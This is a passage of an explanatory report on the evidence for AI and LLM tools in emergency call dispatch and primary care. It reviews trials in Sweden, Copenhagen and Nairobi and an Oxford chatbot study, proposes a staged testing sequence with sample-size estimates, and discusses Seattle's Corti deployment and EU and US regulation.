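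Missing measurements added to the uncertainty. Ambulance crews had not recorded some vital signs in 11–14% of cases. The team filled most of the gaps from hospital records and used multiple imputation for the rest, which estimates each missing value several times, partly at random. Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random number generator's starting number could affect whether the main result was statistically significant. They ask readers not to treat a p-value of 0.05 as the cutoff between success and failure.

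The groups were also uneven, with 660 situations in one and 585 in the other. The team suspects that some dispatchers who got no recommendation tried again to get one. This probably did not distort the result much, because the software blocked simple repeats and the patients in the two groups were similar. If dispatchers did try again, that is an encouraging sign that they wanted the tool's advice.

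### Following advice and being right

Swedish dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the tool recommended in 80.9% of situations. Dispatchers in the group that could not see the tool's scores chose the same patient as the tool in 54.0% of situations, so the recommendation seems to have changed about 27 of every 100 decisions. The net gain was only about 6 correct decisions per 100, because the tool was often wrong. If dispatchers had always followed the tool, they would have picked the sickest patient in 72.2% of situations.

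The dispatchers made almost no use of the coloured marking that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence recommendations. They accepted 81.7% of the high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of the low-confidence ones. Their own judgment was most needed for the low-confidence recommendations, which picked the sickest patient only 67.4% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the high-confidence ones.

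Two differences may explain why Swedish staff followed their tool and Danish staff largely ignored theirs. Swedish dispatchers requested the comparison when they were deciding which patient should get an ambulance, while Copenhagen dispatchers got alerts they hadn't requested in the middle of a call. Following the Swedish tool's recommendation also used no extra resources, because the dispatcher had to send the ambulance to somebody anyway. Acting on a Copenhagen alert meant sending an ambulance and a physician to a patient who, judging by past alerts, probably wasn't in cardiac arrest. Neither trial tested these explanations.

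### Vital signs as a stand-in for outcome

Spangler and colleagues judged who was sickest using the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs such as pulse, breathing rate, oxygen level and temperature. They used the first measurements made after the ambulance reached the patient. The crews who made these measurements did not know whether the dispatcher had seen a recommendation.

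The team chose vital signs as a standard independent of both the model and the nurses. The model had been trained to predict four other outcomes: abnormal findings in the crew's first assessment, treatment by the crew, an urgent drive to hospital, and hospital admission or death. The last three involve decisions by crews or hospital staff, who might treat a patient differently if the dispatcher had called the case urgent. A patient's pulse or temperature is less likely to be affected by the dispatcher's rating.

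This independence is only partial, because the team weighted the model's four predictions so that the combined risk score would behave much like the early warning score in past data. This slightly favours the tool in the comparison. The patient who waits longer also has their vital signs measured later, so if they deteriorate while waiting, a reasonable decision can look like a mistake.

The score is also only a proxy for what happens to the patient. A person with a heart attack can have nearly normal vital signs, and someone with a fever and a fast pulse may recover at home. Above all, sending the ambulance first to the patient with the worst score helps only if arriving sooner changes that patient's outcome, which the trial did not examine. The patients had already waited about half an hour for that first ambulance, and a nurse had judged them all low priority.

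A second analysis partly supports the proxy. At the first of the two centres, the team also compared patients on the four outcomes that the model predicts, and the tool improved the choice by a similar amount (69.6% against 63.0%). The two measures therefore agree about who was sick, but neither shows that anyone recovered because of the tool.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

An LLM agent that answers emergency calls would depend more on callers than on staff. The best evidence on how ordinary people use a language model's medical advice comes from an Oxford experiment that Bean, Payne and colleagues published in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to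 calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a web search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

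When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

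In the transcripts, information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario, because participants left out symptoms or the model misunderstood them. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants began with incomplete information, and only seven of them supplied more later. Second, participants failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them relevant, and participants' final answers were hardly more accurate than the full list.

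Small differences in wording could also have serious consequences. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A physician who rated only the first conversation would not have seen the unsafe advice.

The part of the experiment most relevant to DispatchMAS is where Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with an AI. The simulated users chose the right action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, doing better than the humans on both. Their results were also far more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted how well people would choose an action, and did not predict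 how well people would name conditions.

Li and colleagues' caller agent differs from these simulated users, and a dispatcher agent questioned it. But the Oxford result strengthens the concern that the AI callers in Li and colleagues' study were easier to deal with than real ones, and rating the transcripts could not correct for that.

The experiment has limits as evidence about dispatch. Participants were calm, typed their messages and had nothing at stake. All three models are now old. A good dispatcher also controls the conversation and asks about consciousness and breathing, while these chatbots mostly left participants to decide what to mention. An agent that asks the right questions should miss less information, but a caller could still hear "start pressing on his chest" and not do it.

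### Rated errors and patients' recovery in Nairobi

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, come closest to comparing physicians' ratings with what happened to patients. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built AI Consult, a GPT-4o tool that reads the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The officer always makes the final decision.

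*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to half its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later randomized trial of 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded that trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis.

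| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Korom and colleagues* | | | |
| Visits with a treatment error, according to physicians | About 57% | About 49% | Yes |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 4.3% | 3.8% | No (p = 0.234) |
| *Agweyu and colleagues* | | | |
| Physicians' rating of the treatment plan | Comparison group | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high | Yes |
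| Correct decision on antibiotics for patients with fever | 46% | 42% | No |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | No (p = 0.13) |

In both studies, physicians rated the care as better, but the researchers could not show that patients did better. The first study also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 32% fewer errors in history-taking. Its physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29, so the verdict on any single visit was unreliable. This does not undermine the comparison between the two groups, because the raters were blinded and random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one.

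Physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, yet only about one patient in 23 reported not feeling better eight days later. Most primary care patients recover from coughs and stomach upsets whether or not the prescription was right. Other mistakes, such as a missed case of high blood pressure, cause harm years later. Physicians may therefore correctly identify errors whose effects a phone call the following week could not detect.

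Patients' reports can also mislead. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicine (7.9%, against 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medicine). A patient who wanted antibiotics and got them may go home content even if they were inappropriate, so patients' reports have the same weakness as helpfulness ratings.

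The physicians also saw only the records, not the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the tool prompted them to add missing details. Some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, may therefore come from better note-keeping. Better notes are useful, but a clinician who asks about chest pain and forgets to record the answer has not harmed the patient.

The outcome results leave open whether the tool has an effect. The fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a relative reduction of about 12%, close to the 13% reduction in treatment errors. But the study was too small to distinguish this fall from chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

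### The randomized trial at Penda

The later trial reached almost all of its patients. Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients) than without it (94 of 4,654). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The raw comparison would be misleading if patients at some clinics were sicker or more likely to return.

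Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is an effect few medical tools achieve. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, and mention calculations that detecting modest changes in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients. The outcome also depended partly on opinion, because it included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged without knowing which group the patient was in.

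The more specific measures are a reason to be cautious about the ratings. Physicians rated treatment plans higher when clinicians had the tool, but those clinicians were no better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition. These subgroups were often small, but if the plans had improved as broadly as the ratings suggest, some of that improvement should have appeared in decisions that researchers can check against a rule.

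NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre whose staff worked on the trial, announced the results under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline reflects the favourable ratings, and the opening sentence reports that patient outcomes were unchanged. The announcement also describes the tool as safe. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths recorded in the trial to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare severe harm. They also excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment, so the trial did not include the patients most like those on an urgent ambulance call.

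### Red alerts that clinicians left unanswered

One possible reason why better advice had no clear effect on patients is that clinicians usually did not follow it fully. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

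The earlier study shows that such behaviour can change. In its first weeks, clinicians who saw the red alerts left about as many problems unresolved as clinicians whose alerts were hidden, much as in Copenhagen. Penda then fixed delays in the software, appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, and told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group that could not see the alerts. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% afterwards.

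Some problems appeared only in use. Penda's staff had tested AI Consult extensively before launch and tried to make it fail, but they had to watch clinicians at work to discover that responses slowed down when many people used it at once. Clinicians had often moved on by the time the advice arrived. A dispatcher would have even less patience with a slow system, and physicians reading the same advice afterwards would not know that it had come too late.

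Following advice also takes time. In the earlier study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, although the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. Three extra minutes may be worth it for a better diagnosis in a clinic, but they could be fatal on a cardiac arrest call.

### No published trial of an LLM on live emergency calls

By early December 2026, no research team appears to have published a trial in which a language model handled live emergency medical calls or advised the dispatchers handling them. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) covers 18 studies, found by searching six databases up to 8 August. Only two were randomized trials, and neither tested a language model. The reviewers judged one to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other.

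Two of the 18 studies used language models. One simulated conversations between callers and dispatchers, and the other compared a model's decisions with those of experts on written scenarios. The review excluded preprints and conference papers and used only English search terms, so it could have missed a small or recent trial. But a trial on live emergency calls would be hard to run unnoticed, because an ambulance service would have to cooperate.

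The nearest thing to a live test is an evaluation of ChatCPR, an AI agent that coaches callers through chest compressions. According to UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation*, it covered every required step in simulated calls. Its developers also compared its instructions with those that dispatchers had given in real 911 recordings. Real calls are much better test material than AI-written ones because the callers' panic and confusion are genuine, but these callers were talking to human dispatchers and never heard ChatCPR. The comparison can show that ChatCPR's instructions were more complete, but not that a caller would have understood them or started compressions sooner.

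Some services already use AI for less urgent work. *How the Munich Fire Department's AI operator is modernizing non-emergency dispatch* (Welsch, 2026), published on Microsoft's website, describes one such system. This supplier's account is useful evidence that the system can be installed, but it has no comparison group and provides little evidence about safety.

### Where good advice was lost

The systems' output was usually useful, though far from perfect. The Copenhagen model detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and physicians approved of most of AI Consult's red alerts. The most common problem was that people did not fully act on the advice. Danish dispatchers carried on as before, Kenyan clinicians followed much of the advice only in part, and British volunteers overlooked correct suggestions in their conversations with the systems.

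Staff used the AI's advice in Sweden, where dispatchers asked for a recommendation when they needed one, and at Penda after managers worked on getting clinicians to use it. In both places, decisions improved by the researchers' chosen measure. No study has yet shown that better decisions led to healthier patients, but the trials were too small, too short or not designed to detect that benefit, so they don't rule it out.

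Following alerts more often is not always better. The panel at Penda considered 4.2% of the red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician trained to accept every alert would accept those too.

An infant's death at Penda illustrates that good AI output can fail to help a patient. The infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and AI Consult produced several red alerts that recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens that early in the rollout, and Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the clinician had seen these. A physician rating only the text of the alerts would probably have rated them highly.

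## What evidence would support use on live emergency calls

An LLM agent should pass tests in which its mistakes can't hurt anyone before it is tried on live emergency calls. The table sets out a possible sequence of tests for an agent meant to handle whole calls, including cardiac arrests. The stopping points are matters of judgment, so the team should publish exact limits before it collects any results.

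| Study | What clinicians do | What a good result rules out | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated calls | Rate harm and missed steps without knowing who took the call | Frequent dangerous mistakes in the emergencies tested | Clearly more dangerous mistakes than human dispatchers make, or a fatal one that returns after a fix |
| Patient simulator | Set how fast each illness progresses | Correct advice that usually comes too late | More simulated deaths than with human dispatchers |
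| Silent running | Audit calls on which the agent and the dispatcher disagreed | Recognition of cardiac arrest far below the dispatchers' | Too many missed arrests, overall or for one group of callers |
| Supervised live calls | Listen and take over when necessary | Practical faults that appear within a few hundred calls | Dispatchers who can't take over in time |
| Randomized trial | Confirm outcomes and sit on an independent safety committee | A loss of safety larger than the agreed limit | Evidence of harm, or a result too uncertain to exclude it |
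| Monitoring after launch | Audit missed emergencies and a random sample of calls | A large, lasting decline in performance | A decline that the developers can't explain and reverse |

### Simulated calls with a human comparison

DispatchMAS included few life-critical calls, no human dispatchers and no question about harm. A new study could fill these gaps with much the same technology. It could use 300 written cases, mostly cardiac arrests, strokes, choking and severe bleeding. The rest should be harmless problems that sound similar, such as ordinary faints, so that an agent can't pass by treating every call as an emergency. The agent and a group of working dispatchers would each take all 300 calls by phone. Actors should play some of the callers, since the AI users in the Oxford experiment behaved far more uniformly than people did.

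Physicians, paramedics and dispatchers would then answer questions about specific harms in each transcript. They shouldn't know whether a human or the agent took the call, but an AI's phrasing may reveal this. The team can check by asking the raters to guess. If they guess right much more than half the time, the team should rely more on objective measures, such as how many seconds passed before the dispatcher or agent asked about breathing.

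If the agent and the dispatchers each make a dangerous mistake in 10% of the calls, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 5 percentage points either way. A study of this size can therefore detect an agent that is much worse than a dispatcher, but it can't establish that the two are equally safe.

One bad mistake at this stage does not have to end the project, because the developers can fix it. They should test the fix on cases the agent has never seen, since it may correct the original case without improving how the agent handles similar ones.

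### Simulators that score the patient

Transcripts record what a dispatcher told the caller but not what happened to the patient. Some medical training software also simulates the patient. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) connected Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from 2025, to BodyInteract, a program medical students use for practice. The agent worked from the same screen as the students and chose from the same menus of questions, tests and treatments. The clock kept running while the model worked out its next step, and the patient could get worse during that time.

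In one of the four cases, which resembles a dispatcher's problem, a woman with diabetes feels weak at home from low blood sugar, and a bystander has to give her sugar and call for help. The agent succeeded in all 60 attempts and took 177 seconds on average. Students succeeded in 74 of 78 attempts and averaged 285 seconds, while an emergency physician took 263 seconds in a single attempt. In the three emergency-room cases, the agent also matched or beat the students at completing the case, but it communicated less with patients than the students or the physician did.

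The physician solved the blood sugar case in 6 steps and the agent in almost 13, but the agent took less time. A text simulation that counted only steps would have ranked the agent as slower. The agent may not be as fast on a phone call, because software pressed the buttons for it and the patient's replies came from a menu. A dispatcher has to wait while a frightened caller answers questions, puts the phone down and moves the patient.

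Sixty successes put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 5%, and only for that one case. They are also weak evidence about rare, serious mistakes. In the pneumonia case, students made an error serious enough to end the simulation in 27 of 2,175 attempts. An agent with the same error rate would have a 47% chance of completing 60 attempts without such an error.

A dispatch simulator would need a caller who takes time to act and a patient whose chances of survival fall until someone starts compressions. The Scottish recordings could supply realistic delays. The outcome should also depend on whether the caller understood the instructions, unlike in BodyInteract's blood sugar case, which users can finish without talking to the patient.

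Clinicians would decide how fast each simulated illness progresses and how much each instruction helps. The number of simulated deaths depends on these assumptions, so the team should repeat the comparison with faster and slower decline. If the agent does better than human dispatchers under one assumption and worse under another equally reasonable one, it hasn't passed.

### Silent running

In silent running, the agent listens to live calls and records what it would do, but staff don't see its output. Researchers can then link the calls to ambulance, hospital and cardiac arrest records. They should try to link every call, including those for which the dispatcher sent nobody, because otherwise they'll miss patients whom both the dispatcher and the agent wrongly judged to be well.

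Silent running also needs far fewer calls than a trial. Suppose a centre will accept an agent only if its sensitivity for cardiac arrest is no more than 5 percentage points below that of dispatchers, who recognised 77.5% of arrests in Copenhagen. In a trial that randomly sends each call to the agent or to a dispatcher, the number of arrests needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

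Here p is 0.775 and d is 0.05. The 1.96 limits the chance of passing an agent that is 5 percentage points worse than the dispatchers to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives an agent that is exactly as good as them an 80% chance of passing. The result is about 1,095 arrests per group. In the Copenhagen trial, which did not test a language model, confirmed arrests made up only 0.66% of the calls the software processed, so each group would need about 167,000 calls.

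In silent running, the agent and the dispatcher judge the same calls, so each arrest counts for both and neither gets an easier set by chance. They will both recognise or both miss many of the arrests, and these cancel out of the comparison. Only arrests that one recognised and the other missed affect the result. In the formula, the share of arrests on which they disagree replaces 2p(1 − p).

| Design | Arrests on which they disagree | Arrests needed | Calls needed | Time at 130,000 calls a year |
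|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial, both groups | Not applicable | 2,190 | 334,000 | 31 months |
| Silent running | 35% (no more overlap than chance) | 1,095 | 167,000 | 15 months |
| Silent running | 20% | 628 | 96,000 | 9 months |
| Silent running | 10% | 314 | 48,000 | 4 months |

The shorter times are plausible, since the dispatchers and the model in Copenhagen mostly recognised the same arrests.

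Silent running has a serious weakness for an agent meant to hold the conversation, because the agent receives only the answers to the dispatcher's questions. If the dispatcher asks about breathing at the right moment, the agent gets the answer to a question it might never have asked. The agent can record the question it would have asked at each turn. Clinicians can then judge whether it would have asked about breathing sooner or later than the dispatcher did, but they can't know how the caller would have answered.

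The dispatcher's words can also reveal the answer. Once the dispatcher says "start pressing on his chest", almost any model can tell that the patient is in cardiac arrest. The team should therefore credit the agent with recognising an arrest only if it did so before the dispatcher began to act on it. This rule gives no credit to an agent that would have recognised the arrest unaided five seconds later, so the team should report late recognitions separately.

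The researchers can use the same calls to check whether the agent does worse for some callers. If one arrest in ten involves a caller with limited English, a sample of 628 arrests would contain about 63 such calls. The estimate of the agent's sensitivity for those calls would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. A centre that serves many such callers would need to run the test longer or pool its data with other centres for a more precise estimate.

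Hiding the output creates an ethical problem if the agent turns out to be good. Dispatchers in Copenhagen missed 32 cardiac arrests for which the software had hidden an alert. Hiding an agent's advice is defensible while nobody knows whether the advice would help or distract the dispatcher. An independent committee should review the results at intervals so that silent running doesn't continue after the question is settled.

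### Auditing real calls

A cardiac arrest registry provides a firm answer for fewer than one call in a hundred. For many of the others, clinicians have to judge whether the agent or the dispatcher made a mistake, and listening to randomly chosen calls would waste most of their time.

With a trigger tool, software searches linked records for events that often follow a mistake, and clinicians review only the calls it flags. Spangler, Edmark and colleagues (2020) tested this approach in *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses in Sweden*. For an LLM agent, a trigger might be a second call about the same patient within an hour, or a low-priority patient whom the crew then rushed to hospital. During silent running, a trigger could also be a call that the agent gave a lower priority than the dispatcher did.

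Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 calls contain a dangerous error, and the triggers flag 5,000 calls that include 600 of those errors. Reviewers would find an error in 12% of the flagged calls, compared with 1% of calls chosen at random. But they would miss the other 400 errors in the 95,000 unflagged calls. The team therefore also needs to review a random sample of unflagged calls to estimate the total number of errors.

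Reviewers must still agree on what counts as an error. The hospital reviewers who judged whether deaths were preventable often disagreed, and reviewers of dispatch calls probably will too. At least two people should review each flagged call independently, and the team should publish how often they disagreed.

Reviewers who know a call was flagged also know that something probably went wrong, which can change their verdict. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) measured this effect in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*. They took 21 cases of anaesthesia-related harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They then asked 112 anaesthesiologists to rate the care. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when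 they did the reverse.

An effect of this size could easily reverse a comparison between an agent and a dispatcher if one of them had sicker patients. Reviewers should therefore judge a mixture of flagged and unflagged calls without knowing the patients' outcomes. After they record their verdicts, the team can reveal the outcomes and have the reviewers listen again for anything they missed. Keeping both verdicts preserves the fair comparison and lets the developers learn from the second review.

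### Supervised live calls

If the agent passes silent running, it can talk to real callers while a dispatcher listens, ready to take over immediately. The dispatcher should first ask about consciousness and breathing, and hand the call to the agent only if both answers are reassuring. A few hundred calls may be enough to learn whether callers understand the agent on a bad line, whether they hang up, and whether the agent slows down on a busy evening, as AI Consult did at Penda.

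If 500 such calls pass without a dangerous mistake, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6% by the rule of three. That figure doesn't apply to cardiac arrests, because 500 unselected calls would include only about three arrests at Copenhagen's rate, and the dispatcher's opening questions should screen out most of those.

Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for small, early clinical studies of AI decision support. Researchers who follow it describe errors and malfunctions, how far users agreed with the system, how their use of it changed with experience, and any changes to the system during the study. These details would help another centre judge whether it could expect the same results, though reporting them doesn't make the agent safe.

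The dispatcher who supervises the agent is also part of the test. Someone who has listened to 50 uneventful calls may be slow to react when the agent makes a mistake in the next one. The team can measure this by having an actor call a version of the agent that makes a planned mistake. If dispatchers regularly take over too late, their supervision doesn't protect patients, and the team should stop using the agent on live calls.

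### The randomized trial

Only a trial can show whether callers start compressions as readily for an agent as for a dispatcher. The trial would also need a defensible limit on how many more cardiac arrests the agent may miss than a dispatcher. A centre with 130,000 calls a year would have about 850 arrests, so a limit of 5 percentage points would allow up to 43 more missed arrests a year, which many people would find unacceptable. A limit of 2 points would reduce the number to 17, but the trial would need about 2.1 million calls.

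The trial can be smaller if the agent is better than the dispatchers. If it recognises 80% of arrests, a trial with the 5-point limit would need only about 470 arrests per group. Silent running can give the team an early idea of whether the agent is better.

The trial needs a limit on false alarms as well as a measure of sensitivity, because an agent that treated every call as a cardiac arrest would never miss one. When dispatchers in Copenhagen suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, which could serve as a baseline.

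Survival is the most important outcome, but measuring it requires even more patients. If 10% of patients survive, it would take about 3,500 cardiac arrests per group to show that the agent lowers survival by no more than 2 percentage points. Finding that many would take more than a million calls, so the trial would need several large centres. Time to first compression is a more practical main outcome, and the safety committee can track survival throughout.

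If dispatchers step in whenever the agent goes wrong during a trial, patients in the agent group may do as well as those in the comparison group even though the agent is unsafe without supervision. Researchers should report the number of takeovers and the reason for each. They should also analyze each caller in the group the software assigned, including callers who hang up on the agent and ring back hoping to reach a person.

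Randomly assigning individual calls would work better here than it did in Copenhagen, where dispatchers may have learned from the alerts, because an agent whose software stays fixed can't learn from calls in the other group. Assigning whole centres would be easier to organise but would require more calls, because calls to the same centre resemble each other. If each centre supplied 50 cardiac arrests and differences between centres accounted for 1% of the variation, the trial would need about 50% more arrests than if it assigned calls individually.

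### Monitoring after launch

Developers will want to replace the model soon after the trial, if not during it. A new trial for every update would be impractical, but they shouldn't assume the old version's results apply to the new one. They can replay the simulated calls and the silent-running recordings to the new version in days. If it makes different mistakes from the old one, it should go through another period of silent running before it talks to callers.

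Monthly figures for missed arrests would be too erratic to show a gradual decline in the agent's sensitivity. A centre the size of Copenhagen's has about 71 arrests a month, so the measured sensitivity could be off by 10 percentage points either way by chance. Over a year, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. Staff should therefore also track measures available from every call, such as the time until the agent asks about breathing. Clinicians should review each missed arrest as soon as the registry confirms it.

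The centre also has to be able to switch the agent off, so it needs enough trained dispatchers to take over the agent's calls. A centre that has already cut those jobs may have to leave a faulty agent running.

### Seattle's prompts on live calls

The Seattle Fire Department has used software from Corti on live calls since December 2023 without following a sequence like this. Corti is the Danish company whose model the Copenhagen trial tested. The software monitors all of the department's 911 medical calls, prompts dispatchers, and suggests transferring some callers with apparently minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. In June, Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the department had not told callers about the software or put it through any public review.

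It is unclear whether a language model produces the prompts, because two descriptions of the system could each fit several kinds of AI. A 2019 agreement between Corti and the department describes machine learning that analyses voices and intonation. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the fire chief, Harold Scoggins, told council members in September that the prompts depend on the caller's words, pace and tone.

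The main published result is that transfers to the nurse line rose by 32%. A Corti press release had put the increase at 50%, which the department later corrected. More transfers could mean that more people with sprained ankles got suitable care without an ambulance, or that more people with serious illnesses had to wait for one. Nobody can tell which without knowing what happened to the callers, but the department had no figures on how the AI affected them, and the city doesn't track how long people wait for ambulances that the nurses order. KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) reports that Scoggins acknowledged a gap in oversight.

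The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he reported in 2025 that they hadn't. He still considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more urgent calls. Its record on minor problems doesn't justify that step, because a mistaken transfer would be far more dangerous for callers with more urgent problems.

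Pamela Hogan, 71, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance in 2022 after a transfer to the nurse line, and later died. Her death often comes up in this dispute, but the live prompts played no part in it because they began in 2023. Her case still illustrates what can happen after a bad transfer, whether or not a computer suggested it.

In 2019, long before the launch, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that AI could worsen bias in life-or-death decisions. She recommended precautions, including a plan to inform the public, but the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that her recommendations apparently led to almost no action. She was worried about accents, disabilities and race, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), which also reports that experts want the department to suspend the system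 until a public evaluation is complete. The department introduced the software without a review under Seattle's surveillance ordinance, according to *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026). In Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo objects to the lack of disclosure.

The department's main answer is that dispatchers make every decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This human control is a safeguard, but it is weaker than it sounds. In the Swedish trial, whose tool was not a language model, dispatchers followed low-confidence recommendations almost as often as high-confidence ones.

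Officials said in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but gave no details. A strong evaluation would show the prompts in a random half of eligible calls, hide them in the rest, and compare callers' waiting times, hospital admissions and deaths. This would produce better evidence than continuing as before or switching the system off completely. It would not resolve the complaint about secrecy, so the department would also have to tell the public what it was doing.

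The Seattle Fire Department has been more open about a less risky tool. Its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a pilot, begun in August, in which a Corti product that does include a language model helps ambulance crews write their notes. Crews tell patients about the software where they can, and patients can refuse it. Staff correct the transcript before the language model extracts the medical details, then check the result.

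### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it evaluates emergency calls or sets priorities for sending help. The category explicitly includes medical aid and emergency patient triage, so it would cover a full LLM dispatcher and probably prompts like Seattle's. The rules for such systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

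Under the EU AI Act, developers will have to manage risks, document how the system works, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and monitor the system after launch. Public bodies must assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they use it. The Act sets no minimum sensitivity for cardiac arrest and doesn't require a randomized trial, so a system could comply without anyone having shown that patients do as well with it as with a human dispatcher. If the agent also counts as a medical device, separate EU rules require its maker to provide clinical evidence.

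US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. According to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, the exemption covers software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the reasons for the advice and don't have to rely mainly on the software. An LLM agent that tells a caller to start chest compressions is advising a member of the public, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

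Software that advises only the dispatcher is a less obvious case, but it would also be unlikely to qualify for the exemption. American dispatchers don't have to be health professionals, and in a cardiac arrest they have seconds to act, which leaves little time to review the software's reasons. Even without the exemption, the FDA might not require a trial, because the evidence it asks for depends on the product's risks and the maker's claims about it. A company that describes its product as a tool for transcribing or routing calls may avoid device regulation, even if dispatchers come to rely on it when deciding who needs an ambulance.
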